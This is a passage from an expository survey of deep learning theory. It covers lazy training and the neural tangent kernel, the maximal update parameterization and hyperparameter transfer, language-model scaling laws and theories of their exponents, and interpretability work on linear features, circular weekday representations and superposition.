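The network is almost linear in its parameters when they change little, because the error of a linear approximation grows with the square of the change. For s = 1/√n and 10,000 neurons, each neuron's error is about 0.0001. Multiplying by the scale of 0.01 and adding up the 10,000 neurons gives a total error of about 0.01, which shrinks as the layer widens. For s = 1/n, the total error stays around 1 at any width.

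*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) named the near-linear case lazy training. Researchers call the other case the rich or feature-learning regime. The paper also showed that laziness comes from the scale of the output and does not require a wide network. We can see this in a rescaled version of the two-parameter network, f(x) = α(ab − 1)x, which starts at a = b = 1 so that its output is zero. To fit the example x = 2, y = 6, the network needs α(ab − 1) = 3. With α = 1, training moves both parameters from 1 to 2, but with α = 100 it moves them only to about 1.015.

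### The neural tangent kernel

A lazy network stays close to its linear approximation around the starting parameters θ₀:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

Here ∇f lists the slopes of the output with respect to the parameters. The approximation is linear in θ but can be highly nonlinear in x. Training it amounts to linear regression with the entries of ∇f(x; θ₀) as features. These features never change, so the result depends only on their dot products:

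K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀)

This is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018. In the two-parameter example, it equals α²(a² + b²)xx′. During training, a² + b² rises from 2 to 8 when α = 1, but only from 2 to 2.06 when α = 100, so the kernel is nearly fixed in the second case.

With squared error and small steps, training a lazy network gives the same answer as kernel regression:

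f(x) = f₀(x) + k(x)ᵀK⁻¹(y − f₀)

The vector k(x) holds the kernel values between x and each training input, the matrix K holds the kernel values between pairs of training inputs, and y − f₀ lists the errors at the start of training.

Theorists can use this formula to answer several questions that are very hard for networks in general. If K is invertible, training reaches zero loss, because the loss of the linearized model is convex. Theorists can also predict the test error on a given target from the statistics of the inputs. The predictions cover double descent, the preference for simple functions, and how that preference depends on the architecture. Simon and colleagues also cite evidence that the fine-tuning of language models is close to linear, but there the approximation starts from pretrained parameters, so the network already has useful features.

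### What a fixed kernel misses

Chizat and colleagues tested both output scales in a student–teacher experiment. A teacher network with three ReLU neurons labelled 100-dimensional inputs, and a larger student network of the same form learned to match it. The test error of large students stayed close to zero with the 1/n scale, but students with the 1/√n scale generalized poorly as they grew wider.

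Simon and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 student neurons and only two input dimensions, so they could plot the weights. They set the output scale to α/n. With α = 0.1, the student's weights grew and clustered around the teacher's three directions. With α = 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss fell.

The difference is also large on photographs. Chizat and colleagues trained widened image classifiers on CIFAR-10 in the normal way and in a lazy version:

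| Network | Test accuracy, normal | Test accuracy, lazy | Training accuracy, lazy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 89.7% | 61.7% | 61.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 91.0% | 56.7% | 55.0% |

Part of this gap is a failure of optimization, since the lazy networks did not fit their training data. Chizat and colleagues cite a specially designed linearized network that reached 77.4 percent and a method with fixed random features that reached 84.2 percent, but both results are still below those of the normally trained networks.

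Single-index models help explain the advantage of learned features. In these models, the target depends on the input only through one hidden direction, y = g(w\*·x). Multi-index models, such as the teacher with three neurons, have a few hidden directions.

Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in 100 dimensions and g is a pure cubic pattern, with no linear part. There are 171,600 independent cubic patterns on this sphere, and each hidden direction corresponds to a different mixture of them. With a fixed kernel, the learned function is a combination of n functions, one for each training example. With 10,000 examples, any kernel chosen beforehand can therefore capture at most 10,000/171,600 of the signal, or about 6 percent, averaged over all possible hidden directions. A network that can turn its weights towards w\* needs to find only 100 numbers. Simon and colleagues cite several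 proofs that nonlinear networks learn targets like this from fewer examples than kernel methods need. Finding the direction can still be slow if, as with parity, there is no simpler pattern to learn first.

Lazy training also makes pretraining useless. Yang and Hu (2020) proved in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* that, in the kernel limit, a pretrained network is no better a starting point for a new task than a random one. The support company's approach depends on pretraining, so the kernel limit cannot describe how its model was made.

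### The maximal update parameterization

A parameterization is a set of rules for how starting weights, learning rates and fixed multipliers change with width. Yang and Hu classified all the parameterizations in which these quantities are powers of the width, excluding those in which activations explode or the network's function never changes. Each remaining one leads to either feature learning or training with a fixed kernel, but not both. Their proof covers fully connected networks with certain smooth nonlinearities, trained by SGD for a number of steps that does not grow with width.

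At large widths, the default settings in common software are unstable unless the learning rate falls as 1/n, where n is the width, and then they give a fixed kernel. Take the linear network f(x) = Σvᵢuᵢx. By default, each uᵢ starts with size about 1 and each vᵢ with size about 1/√n. At x = 1, a training step adds θuᵢ to vᵢ and θvᵢ to uᵢ, where θ depends on the error and the learning rate. The change in the vᵢ adds θΣuᵢ² to the output, or about θn, while the change in the uᵢ adds θΣvᵢ², or about θ. With θ = 0.01, the first contribution is 2.6 at width 256 and 41 at width 4,096. Dividing every learning rate by n would keep the output stable, but it would also reduce the second contribution to about θ/n, which vanishes in wide networks.

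Yang and Hu's solution is the maximal update parameterization (µP), which lets every layer change as much as possible without an explosion. In this example, µP starts the vᵢ at about 1/n, divides their learning rate by n, and multiplies the learning rate of the uᵢ by n. Both layers then change the output by about θ at any width.

Yang and Hu calculated the infinite-width µP limit exactly for two tasks, learning word embeddings and recognizing handwritten characters from a few examples. The infinite network outperformed both the neural tangent kernel and finite networks, and the finite networks approached its performance as they got wider.

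### Tuning a small model for a large one

*Tensor Programs V* (2022) extends µP to Adam. Since Adam changes each weight by roughly the learning rate, a neuron in a hidden layer adds up the effects of n changes of that size. These tend to point the same way, so the learning rate has to fall as 1/n. For a learning rate of 0.003 tuned at width 256, the rules give these settings at width 4,096:

| Weights | Adam learning rate | Variance of starting weights |
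|---|---|---|
| Input layer | 0.003 | unchanged |
| Hidden layers | 0.00019 | divided by 16 |
| Output layer | 0.00019 | divided by 256 |

Hyperparameter transfer uses such rules to carry settings from a small model to a large one. Without µP, the best learning rate for a fully connected network on CIFAR-10 changed by about a factor of ten between widths 256 and 8,192.

The largest test in *Tensor Programs V* used a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. The researchers reduced its width from 4,096 to 256, which left about 40 million parameters, and tuned the small model by random search. The search took 7 percent as much compute as pretraining the large model. With the settings it found, the large model performed about as well as the published GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters. Its validation loss was 1.98, against 2.03 for a new run with the original settings. But that new run used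 lower numerical precision and, by mistake, a different form of attention, so µP may not account for all of the improvement.

The experiment with BERT-large, a language model with 350 million parameters, gives clearer evidence. Settings tuned on a 13-million-parameter model lowered BERT-large's test loss from 1.731 to 1.683, and the whole search used about as much compute as one pretraining run. Copying settings without µP made training diverge. Even with µP, the researchers did not expect settings that control overfitting, such as dropout, to transfer, because the right values also depend on the data.

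Transferring a learning rate from a small model to a large one is useful only if the best learning rate settles at widths where the loss is still improving. If the small model already behaved like the large one, there would be no need to train the large one. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that a few statistics of the network's matrices settle quickly and approximately determine the best settings. In 2026, Hayou proved that the best learning rate converges for deep linear networks under µP. But as *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) points out, convergence alone does not guarantee that transfer is fast.

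### Depth, experts and longer training

In transformers, each block adds its output to a running total h:

h ← h + L^(−α)F(h)

Here L is the number of layers, and α controls how quickly each block's contribution shrinks as L grows. In the limit of infinite depth, h changes smoothly from layer to layer if α = 1, and behaves like a random walk if α = ½.

Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, tested models with 2 to 128 layers and found that the best learning rate transferred reliably across depth only with α = 1. They argued that with α = ½, the features each layer learns stay close to those of its linear approximation. Training with α = 1 took 12 percent less computing power than µP alone for 1.9-billion-parameter models of the best shape, and 34 percent less for models with 179 layers.

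*Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration* (Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues, 2025) reports results on depth that conflict with those of Dey and colleagues. Transfer worked with both values of α, and α = ½ gave a slightly lower loss in the largest model. The paper notes that the code Dey and colleagues released departs from their recommended setting for one part of AdamW, but nobody has shown that this explains the conflict. Some correction for depth does seem necessary. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports that, with a variant of Muon, the best learning rate fell from 0.016 at 8 layers to 0.008 at 24 without a depth correction, but stayed between 0.014 and 0.016 with one.

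Mixture-of-experts models need further rules. Their layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. *μ-Parametrization for Mixture of Experts* (2025) still described extending µP to these models as an open challenge. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Experts Layers* (Jiang, Bordelon and colleagues, 2026) derived rules for the number and size of experts, provided the share of active experts stays fixed. They tuned models with 38 million active parameters and transferred the settings to models with about 2 billion parameters in total. In *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026), the best learning rate also transferred from a model with 5.6 billion parameters to a wider one with 20.7 billion.

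The best learning rate falls as training gets longer, but theory and measurement differ on how fast. Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat training as a noisy continuous process and derive a rate inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tokens at a fixed batch size. Using this rule along with those for width and depth, they transferred settings from a model with 50 million parameters to a run with about 600 times as much computation. But *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) reports that the square root lowers the rate too much and that a cube root fits better. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) also uses a cube root, though no well-tested theory predicts it. With 16 times as many tokens, the square-root rule divides the learning rate by 4 and the cube-root rule by about 2.5.

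### Did anyone need the theory?

Practitioners can find some of these rules by trial and error. The K2 Team's rule scales the learning rate as the inverse square root of the number of parameters. At a fixed depth, the number of parameters grows as the square of the width, so this is the same as the 1/width rule. The simple estimate for Adam above also gives the 1/width rule, without taking an infinite-width limit.

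A fitted formula may even work better than µP transfer. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, trained mixture-of-experts models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters at several learning rates. They found that the best rate fell as N^(−0.22)D^(−0.35), where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. They then trained models with 4 and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, setting the learning rate with either this formula or µP transfer. The models that used the formula scored higher on English and Chinese knowledge tests throughout training. They also found no significant gain from giving different parts of the network their own learning rates, as µP does.

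This is the best evidence against relying on µP at large scale. But the version of transfer that Zhou and colleagues used also included the square-root rule for training length, so the comparison does not test the width rule alone. Their result on separate learning rates also conflicts with the findings of Mlodozeniec and colleagues, who tuned many settings separately for 13 types of component. Small models with a single shared group of settings needed 2.3 times as much training to match those with separate settings. After transfer to the large model, separate settings still gave a 1.32-fold speedup. Zhou and colleagues tuned only learning rates, and for only four groups of components, which may explain part of the difference.

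Fitted formulas also vary between training recipes. The K2 Team's exponent for model size was about −0.5, while Zhou and colleagues' was −0.22. The formulas also don't show when they will stop working. A theory can show which quantities to hold fixed. Jiang and colleagues found the exponents for their rules with simple estimates, but they needed a full analysis of the infinite limit to show that training behaves consistently as the number of experts grows, as long as the share of active experts stays the same. For width alone, the objection is mostly right about the rule itself. Theory has more to offer when several dimensions grow together and simple estimates don't settle what to do.

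### Are finite networks approximations to infinite ones?

Many theorists believe that a finite network approximates an infinite one, much as the grid cells in a weather model approximate a continuous atmosphere. Simon and colleagues call this the discretization hypothesis. It implies that finite size generally worsens performance and is worthwhile only because it saves data, time, memory or computation.

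*Tensor Programs V* trained four-layer transformers with widths from 256 to 32,768, using the same settings under µP. Wider models matched or beat narrower ones at almost every point in training. But the right limit is not always clear, because when width and the amount of data both go to infinity, the result can depend on the ratio between them.

The hypothesis would be false if finite size had a general benefit that no limit can reproduce. Researchers could look for tasks where a narrow network predicts new data better than a wide one, with both well tuned under µP. They would then try to give the wide network the same advantage through added noise, weight decay or earlier stopping. If these attempts failed across many tasks, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis.

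Finite learning rates are a borderline case, because the central flow reproduces their effect with a continuous equation, but only by adding a term for the oscillations. Making the hypothesis precise would require deciding whether such corrected equations count as limits.

### Can theory derive every setting?

µP gives the factor of 16 between the learning rates at widths 256 and 4,096, but the value of 0.003 still comes from a search. Simon and colleagues ask whether theory could eventually remove the need to search for any setting.

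A fair test of the theory would use an architecture and a dataset for which nobody has tuned the training settings. Theorists would derive every setting and publish the values before another team ran a full search. The theory would pass if the search improved the loss by no more than the usual variation between runs with different random starting points.

Some settings, such as batch size, also depend on what the user wants. Very small batches use the least total computation, while very large ones need the fewest steps and can finish sooner. A theory could derive this trade-off exactly, but a company would still have to decide how much to pay for a faster result.

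## Why loss falls predictably with scale, and what the data contributes

A language model's loss falls along a smooth curve, called a scaling law, as the model and its training data grow. Marin used one to forecast its large model's final loss. Scaling laws are probably the most reliable regularity in deep learning, but nobody can derive how steep they are.

The most widely used formula for the loss of a model with N parameters, trained on D tokens, is

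L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- E is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody can know for certain which word a writer will choose next.
- A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters.
- B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text for a limited number of steps.

The exponents α and β determine how fast the last two terms shrink. With α = 0.34, halving the model-size term takes 2^(1/0.34), or about 7.7, times as many parameters. Halving it again takes 59 times the original number.

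### Two measurements that disagreed

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. When only model size limited performance, the loss fell as N^(−0.076), where N is the number of parameters, so doubling the parameters lowered the loss by about 5 percent. When only data limited performance, the loss fell as D^(−0.095), where D is the number of tokens in the dataset.

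"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also works out how to divide a fixed amount of computing power C between model size and data. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The best model size grew as C^0.73, so a developer with ten times the computing power should train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much data.

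Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and found that model size and data should grow equally with training compute C, each as about C^0.5. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, which is the source of the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla clearly outperformed Gopher, which used about the same compute for 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers often train small models on much more data than this ratio implies, because small models are cheaper to run.

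Hoffmann and colleagues thought the earlier study had gone wrong by using the same learning rate schedule for runs of every length. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this by reproducing the first result and then correcting the setup one step at a time:

| Setup | Exponent a in N ∝ C^a |
|---|---|
| Close to the 2020 study | 0.84 |
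| Counting the cost of the last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorter learning rate warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Learning rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 |
| Settings tuned for each model size, without decay | 0.50 |

The schedule made little difference. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, agree but attribute much more of the gap to how parameters were counted. The 2020 study left out embedding parameters, which make up a large share of a small model. When Pearce and Song simulated small models from Hoffmann and colleagues' formula and left out the same parameters, they got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78.

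The two studies also report very different exponents for the loss itself, partly because Kaplan and colleagues' formulas have no term E for the irreducible loss. Leaving out E means treating this loss as if more parameters could remove it, which makes the curve look flatter. With the corrected constants given below and unlimited data, the apparent exponent would be about 0.11 at 100 million parameters and 0.06 at a billion. Their reported exponent of 0.076 lies between these values, although the underlying α is 0.35.

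### How firm are the constants?

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of Hoffmann and colleagues' data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published figure, then refitted the formula.

| | Original fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406 | 482 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Best tokens per parameter, at Chinchilla's scale | about 70 | about 20 |

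The original fitting program stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up. The constants it produced were also inconsistent with the ratio of training tokens to parameters that Hoffmann and colleagues had used for Chinchilla.

With the new constants, Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.97, of which the two reducible terms make up 0.16. Halving both terms would take about 50 times as much compute and lower the total loss by 4 percent.

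The ratio of 20 is less sensitive to errors in parameter counts than the exponents are. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the published counts could be off by as much as 15 percent without changing the ratio much. But when they shifted every model's count up or down by up to about 40 million parameters, the fitted α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48. Errors like this happen when researchers disagree about whether to count embeddings. A measured α of 0.35 is therefore only modest support for a theory that predicts 0.33.

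### Four explanations of the exponents

Sharma and Kaplan proposed in 2020 that the exponent α depends on the dimension of the data. Photographs have millions of pixel values, but realistic photographs may lie near a surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions. If the manifold has d dimensions, a network with N parameters can divide it into about N patches, each about N^(−1/d) across. If the network fits a linear function on each patch, its error is proportional to the patch width squared. The loss grows as the square of this error, so it falls as N^(−4/d), and α is 4/d. An α of 0.34 then implies about 12 dimensions, while 0.076 implies about 53, so the estimated dimension depends heavily on whether the fit includes E.

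A second explanation comes from kernel regression, which learns the patterns with the largest eigenvalues first. If pattern k carries a share of the target proportional to k^(−1−a), and n examples are enough to learn roughly the first n patterns, the unlearned patterns add up to an error proportional to n^(−a). The exponent is smaller if the kernel's eigenvalues fall too slowly. Researchers can measure a before training, so this explanation is easy to test for kernels. But language models learn their own features, and *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes that exponents can change when a network learns features.

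Michaud and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a model learns many separate skills, some common and some very rare. They assumed that the share of tokens that need the k-th most common skill is proportional to k^(−1−α). If a model with N parameters has room for a number of skills proportional to N and learns the most common first, the missing skills add a loss proportional to N^(−α). Each skill also takes some minimum number of examples to learn, and rarer skills need more text to reach it. When data is the limit, the added loss is therefore proportional to D^(−β), where D is the number of training tokens and β = α/(1 + α).

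With the original α of 0.339, this relation predicts β = 0.253, fairly close to the original 0.285. With the refitted α, it predicts 0.258, but the refitted β is 0.366 with a standard error of 0.02. So the corrected constants are evidence against the simplest version of the skills account.

The fourth explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than its layers have dimensions, so the features overlap. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) showed in a toy model that the squared overlap shrinks in proportion to one over the width. When superposition is strong, the loss also falls in proportion to one over the width for a wide range of feature frequencies. When it is weak, the network represents only the most common features, and the scaling exponent of the loss depends on how frequent the remaining features are, much as in the skills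 account.

If a transformer keeps its proportions as it grows, its number of parameters is proportional to the cube of its width. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, combine the width result with a loss term that shrinks in inverse proportion to depth, which gives α = 1/3. They also derive an exponent of 1/3 for training time from the way the output layer turns scores into probabilities. On this view, the data affect A and B but not the exponents. The evidence is better for the time exponent, which ranged from 0.31 to 0.37 when Liu and Gore let it vary freely for four Pythia models. For width and depth, they set the exponents in advance and fitted three constants to only six Pythia models, though data from two other model families also agreed.

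Other results are hard to explain by the data alone or the architecture alone. In 2026, Barkeshli and colleagues found power laws even for models trained on random walks on graphs, where the data had no obvious power law. *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026) describes six classifiers trained to recognize particle jets from top quarks, with exponents ranging from 0.037 to 0.105 on the same task. It also cites work in which changing the training data changed the exponents of identical architectures.

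### Predicting an exponent from text

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt so far to calculate a scaling exponent from data. Its theory concerns how far back in a text a model can usefully look, and it applies when data is the only limit on performance.

The correlation between tokens n positions apart falls as n^(−κ). An estimate of this correlation from P tokens of text has a random error of about 1/√P. The model can therefore detect correlations only up to a distance n\* proportional to P^(1/(2κ)), so more data lets it use a longer context.

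The second measurement is the entropy of the next token given the previous n tokens. This is the lowest loss any model could reach with that much context, and it approaches its limit as n^(−γ). If the model quickly learns to use everything within its reach, its remaining excess loss comes from the text beyond n\*:

excess loss ∝ P^(−γ/(2κ))

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the formula on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, and on WikiText, which consists of Wikipedia articles. The observed ranges in this table are 95 percent intervals from the eight smallest training sets:

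| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy exponent γ | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| Correlation exponent κ | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Predicted data exponent | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Observed data exponent | 0.173–0.185 | 0.147–0.161 |

For TinyStories, ten times as much data extends the useful context by a factor of 3.7. The theory also predicts that the loss curves for different context lengths coincide after rescaling with γ and κ, which is a harder test than matching one slope. The curves largely do coincide. The one exception is a LLaMA-style model, whose curves line up better with κ near 0.65.

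The result is impressive because nobody adjusted the formula to fit the learning curves. But the prediction still requires some training, because Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of trained models. Counting words is not enough to measure it, since most long contexts appear only once. Several architectures gave consistent values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text, but the estimate for WikiText rests on only three points. The experiments also reached useful contexts of only a few tens of tokens, while current models can process more than 100,000.

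These exponents are well below the 0.37 in the refitted formula. Liu and Gore suggest that the two theories describe different stages of training. Early on, a model spreads its probability over many possible tokens, and the statistics of the text determine the exponent. Later, its predictions become confident and the exponent takes the universal value of 1/3. Differences in how the teams fit their curves may also explain part of the conflict. Cagnetta and colleagues fitted straight lines to the logarithm of the loss without first subtracting the irreducible part, which makes an exponent look smaller.

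### What a theory of data would contain

Simon and colleagues ask which small set of statistics determines what a model learns, and whether these statistics change with the model and the stage of training. Cagnetta and colleagues partly answer this for text. With very little data, a model can learn only how common each token is. With more data, it can use correlations between neighbouring tokens, then between more distant ones. For photographs, a natural candidate is the spectrum, which measures how much of the variation is in coarse patterns and how much is in fine detail. Neither description identifies the facts or rules that the data contain.

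Toy models help here because researchers know their structure exactly. In 2024, Cagnetta and colleagues introduced the random hierarchy model, which works like an artificial grammar. It starts with one symbol at the top of a tree. In a simple version, each symbol has m possible replacements, each a pair of symbols from the level below. Choosing among them at random produces a text of 2 tokens after one round, 4 after two and 8 after three. No two symbols share a replacement, so a reader who knows the rules can work back up the tree.

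A learner sees only the tokens at the bottom. Pairs that come from the same hidden symbol appear in the same surroundings, so the learner can learn that they are interchangeable and treat them as one unit. It can then do the same with these units one level up. But each level adds a random choice, which weakens the correlations between tokens by a factor of about m. With m = 2, each level doubles the distance between related tokens and halves their correlation, so κ = 1. Because random error shrinks only as 1/√P, the learner needs four times as much text for each new level.

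Deep networks can learn such grammars this way, one level at a time. Kernel methods and shallow networks cannot build up the intermediate units, so the number of possible contexts they must handle grows exponentially with length. Among deep networks, convolutional networks learned one version of the task from less data than transformers, because they apply the same operation at every position. Real text is less regular than the grammar. In WikiText, correlations fall at one rate up to about 32 tokens and at another beyond that.

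### What the loss leaves open

Models with lower loss usually have better abilities, as Chinchilla's results show. But the loss is an average over all tokens, so a rare ability hardly affects it. Suppose the support company's model needs to compare dates on one token in 100,000. If learning to do so lowers the loss on those tokens by 1 nat, the average loss falls by only 0.00001. Marin's forecast was accurate to 0.2 percent, which for a loss near 2 is an error of 0.004, 400 times as large as that drop.

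In the skills account, each skill may appear abruptly, but the total loss falls steadily because thousands of skills appear at different times. In 2022, Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which language models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size and then improved sharply. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that the choice of score creates many of these jumps. If an answer has 20 tokens and counts only when all of them are right, raising the accuracy per token from 90 to 99 percent raises the score from 12 to 82 percent. That explains the shape of some curves, but predicting when a model will solve a task still requires predicting its accuracy on that task, which L(N, D) doesn't provide.

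Two models with equal loss can also have different abilities. Depending on their training data, one may be more accurate on chemistry and the other on law.

### Learning from less text

Children learn to speak from far less language than models use. The organizers of the BabyLM challenge, a competition to train models on small amounts of text, estimated in 2023 that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by early adolescence. The largest K2-Horizon model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in its first stage, more than 100,000 times as much. According to the refitted formula, even an infinitely large model trained on 100 million tokens would have an excess loss of 2.5 nats per token, compared with 0.03 for one trained on 15.1 trillion. The 2.5 figure is a rough guide, because it extrapolates far below the 5 billion tokens where the original experiments began.

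The comparison isn't entirely fair, because children also see, touch and get replies, and no child learns as many facts as a language model. Still, children show that learning a language doesn't require as much text as current models need.

The question has become practical because, as *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) notes, developers have used up much of the available high-quality text. In 2025, Kim and colleagues studied how to train when data is scarce but computing power is plentiful. Repeating the data and enlarging the model eventually led to overfitting. They got much further by using about 30 times the usual weight decay and averaging the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimated that, at 200 million tokens, the combined method could match the standard one with about a fifth of the data. Sorscher and colleagues showed in 2022 that discarding the less useful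 examples can also help, by making error fall faster than a power law.

Liu and Gore think that large training runs are limited more by the number of training steps than by the supply of new text, provided the text is varied enough. If so, repeating good data should keep helping for longer than the usual formula suggests. But a fivefold saving is small compared with the gap between how much data models and children need, and no theory of scaling explains how people learn from so little.

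### The decisive test

Simon and colleagues think the decisive test of a theory of scaling is whether it can predict exponents from first principles. To run this test, researchers would choose several datasets and architectures, agree on how to count parameters and whether to subtract E, and publish their predictions before anyone trained the models.

The datasets would need to be very different. The predicted ranges are 0.172 to 0.198 for TinyStories and 0.116 to 0.166 for WikiText, so a small error in either could make them overlap. A more revealing comparison would use the same text in its original order and with its sentences shuffled. Shuffling leaves the word frequencies unchanged but destroys most long-range correlations. If Cagnetta and colleagues are right, the data exponent should change by an amount they can calculate from the new γ and κ. If Liu and Gore are right, well-trained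 models should keep an exponent near 1/3, and only the constants should change. Repeating the experiment with transformers, convolutional networks and other architectures would test whether the text alone sets the exponent.

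## What networks represent inside, and whether different networks agree

Researchers study a model's activations to find out what it has learned that its average loss doesn't show. A layer's activations for one token are a list of numbers, or vector, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. If the support company's model uses the purchase date in "I bought this 45 days ago", these vectors must contain that date in some form. Researchers disagree about what that form is and whether another network would use the same one.

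### Features as directions

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network encodes each feature as a direction in activation space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write the activation vector as

h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

where Wᵢ is the direction for feature i and xᵢ is the strength of that feature. A feature such as an angry tone can depend on the text in a complicated way. Only the step from feature strengths to activations has to be linear.

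There is good reason to expect this, because each neuron in the next layer starts with a weighted sum of the activations and can pick out a feature in one step if the feature lies along a direction. Word vectors gave early evidence, since subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". Researchers have since trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to find directions that predict particular properties. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes probes that recover places, dates and the truth of statements from activations.

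A probe can find information that the model never uses. In a stronger test, called steering, researchers add a direction to the model's activations and check whether its behaviour changes. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites successful steering experiments, such as changing whether a model refuses requests. But it says the strongest form of the hypothesis, that networks encode all features as universal, cleanly separated directions, is almost certainly false for transformers.

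*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations they treat as the same. For example, multiplying all activations in a layer by an invertible matrix, and undoing this before the next layer, leaves the model's outputs unchanged. The matrix can change the angle between two features, so that angle has no meaning if the two versions count as the same representation. It does have meaning if only rotated versions count as the same, because rotation preserves angles.

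### Weekdays on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found features that need more than one direction. In the open language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the activations for the days of the week lie in order around a circle, as do those for the months. A point on a circle has two coordinates, but Engels and colleagues count the circle as one feature because no rotation of the coordinates splits it into parts that vary independently or are never active together. The coordinates aren't independent because knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other.

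To test whether models use these circles, researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. They then moved the model's activation to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of that activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, so having the representation doesn't guarantee that a model can use it.

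The positions between the days are less meaningful than they look. Engels and colleagues noticed that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and two other models. When they moved an early activation around the circle at constant speed, the output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between. Clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart.

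Their best evidence comes from prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large step off the circle changed it by one to two hours. The model therefore represents the time of day, but not on the weekday circle. Days of the week take only seven values, however, so continuous features such as colour may behave differently.

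### Superposition

A layer with d dimensions can have only d perpendicular directions, and a language model probably needs many more features than that. It can store them in overlapping directions, which is called superposition. One explanation of scaling laws also involves superposition.

A layer with two dimensions can encode three features by placing their directions 120 degrees apart, so that the dot product of any two is −0.5. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, reading the activation along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero, leaving the correct 1, 0 and 0. If the first two features are both active at strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the ReLU returns both features at half strength.

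Whether this is acceptable depends on how often features are active together. If each of three features is independently active on half of all inputs, two or more are active together on half of all inputs. If each is active on 1 percent of inputs, two or more are active together on only 0.03 percent.

Elhage and colleagues showed in 2022 that small networks learn such arrangements in training. The networks had to compress five features of different importance into two dimensions, then recover them with a ReLU. When the features were often active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the network stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90 percent, it stored all five in a pentagon. Neighbouring unit vectors in a pentagon have a dot product of 0.31, so each active feature adds a positive error to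 its neighbours' outputs. A ReLU removes only negative values, but the network can subtract a constant first, which removes the error and also weakens the signal. Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how far these results would apply to real networks.

Large layers can fit far more nearly perpendicular directions. A simple argument about random vectors shows that 4,096 dimensions can fit at least 28,000 unit vectors whose pairwise dot products all stay below 0.1 in absolute value. Raising the limit to 0.2 increases the guaranteed number to about 6 × 10¹⁷.

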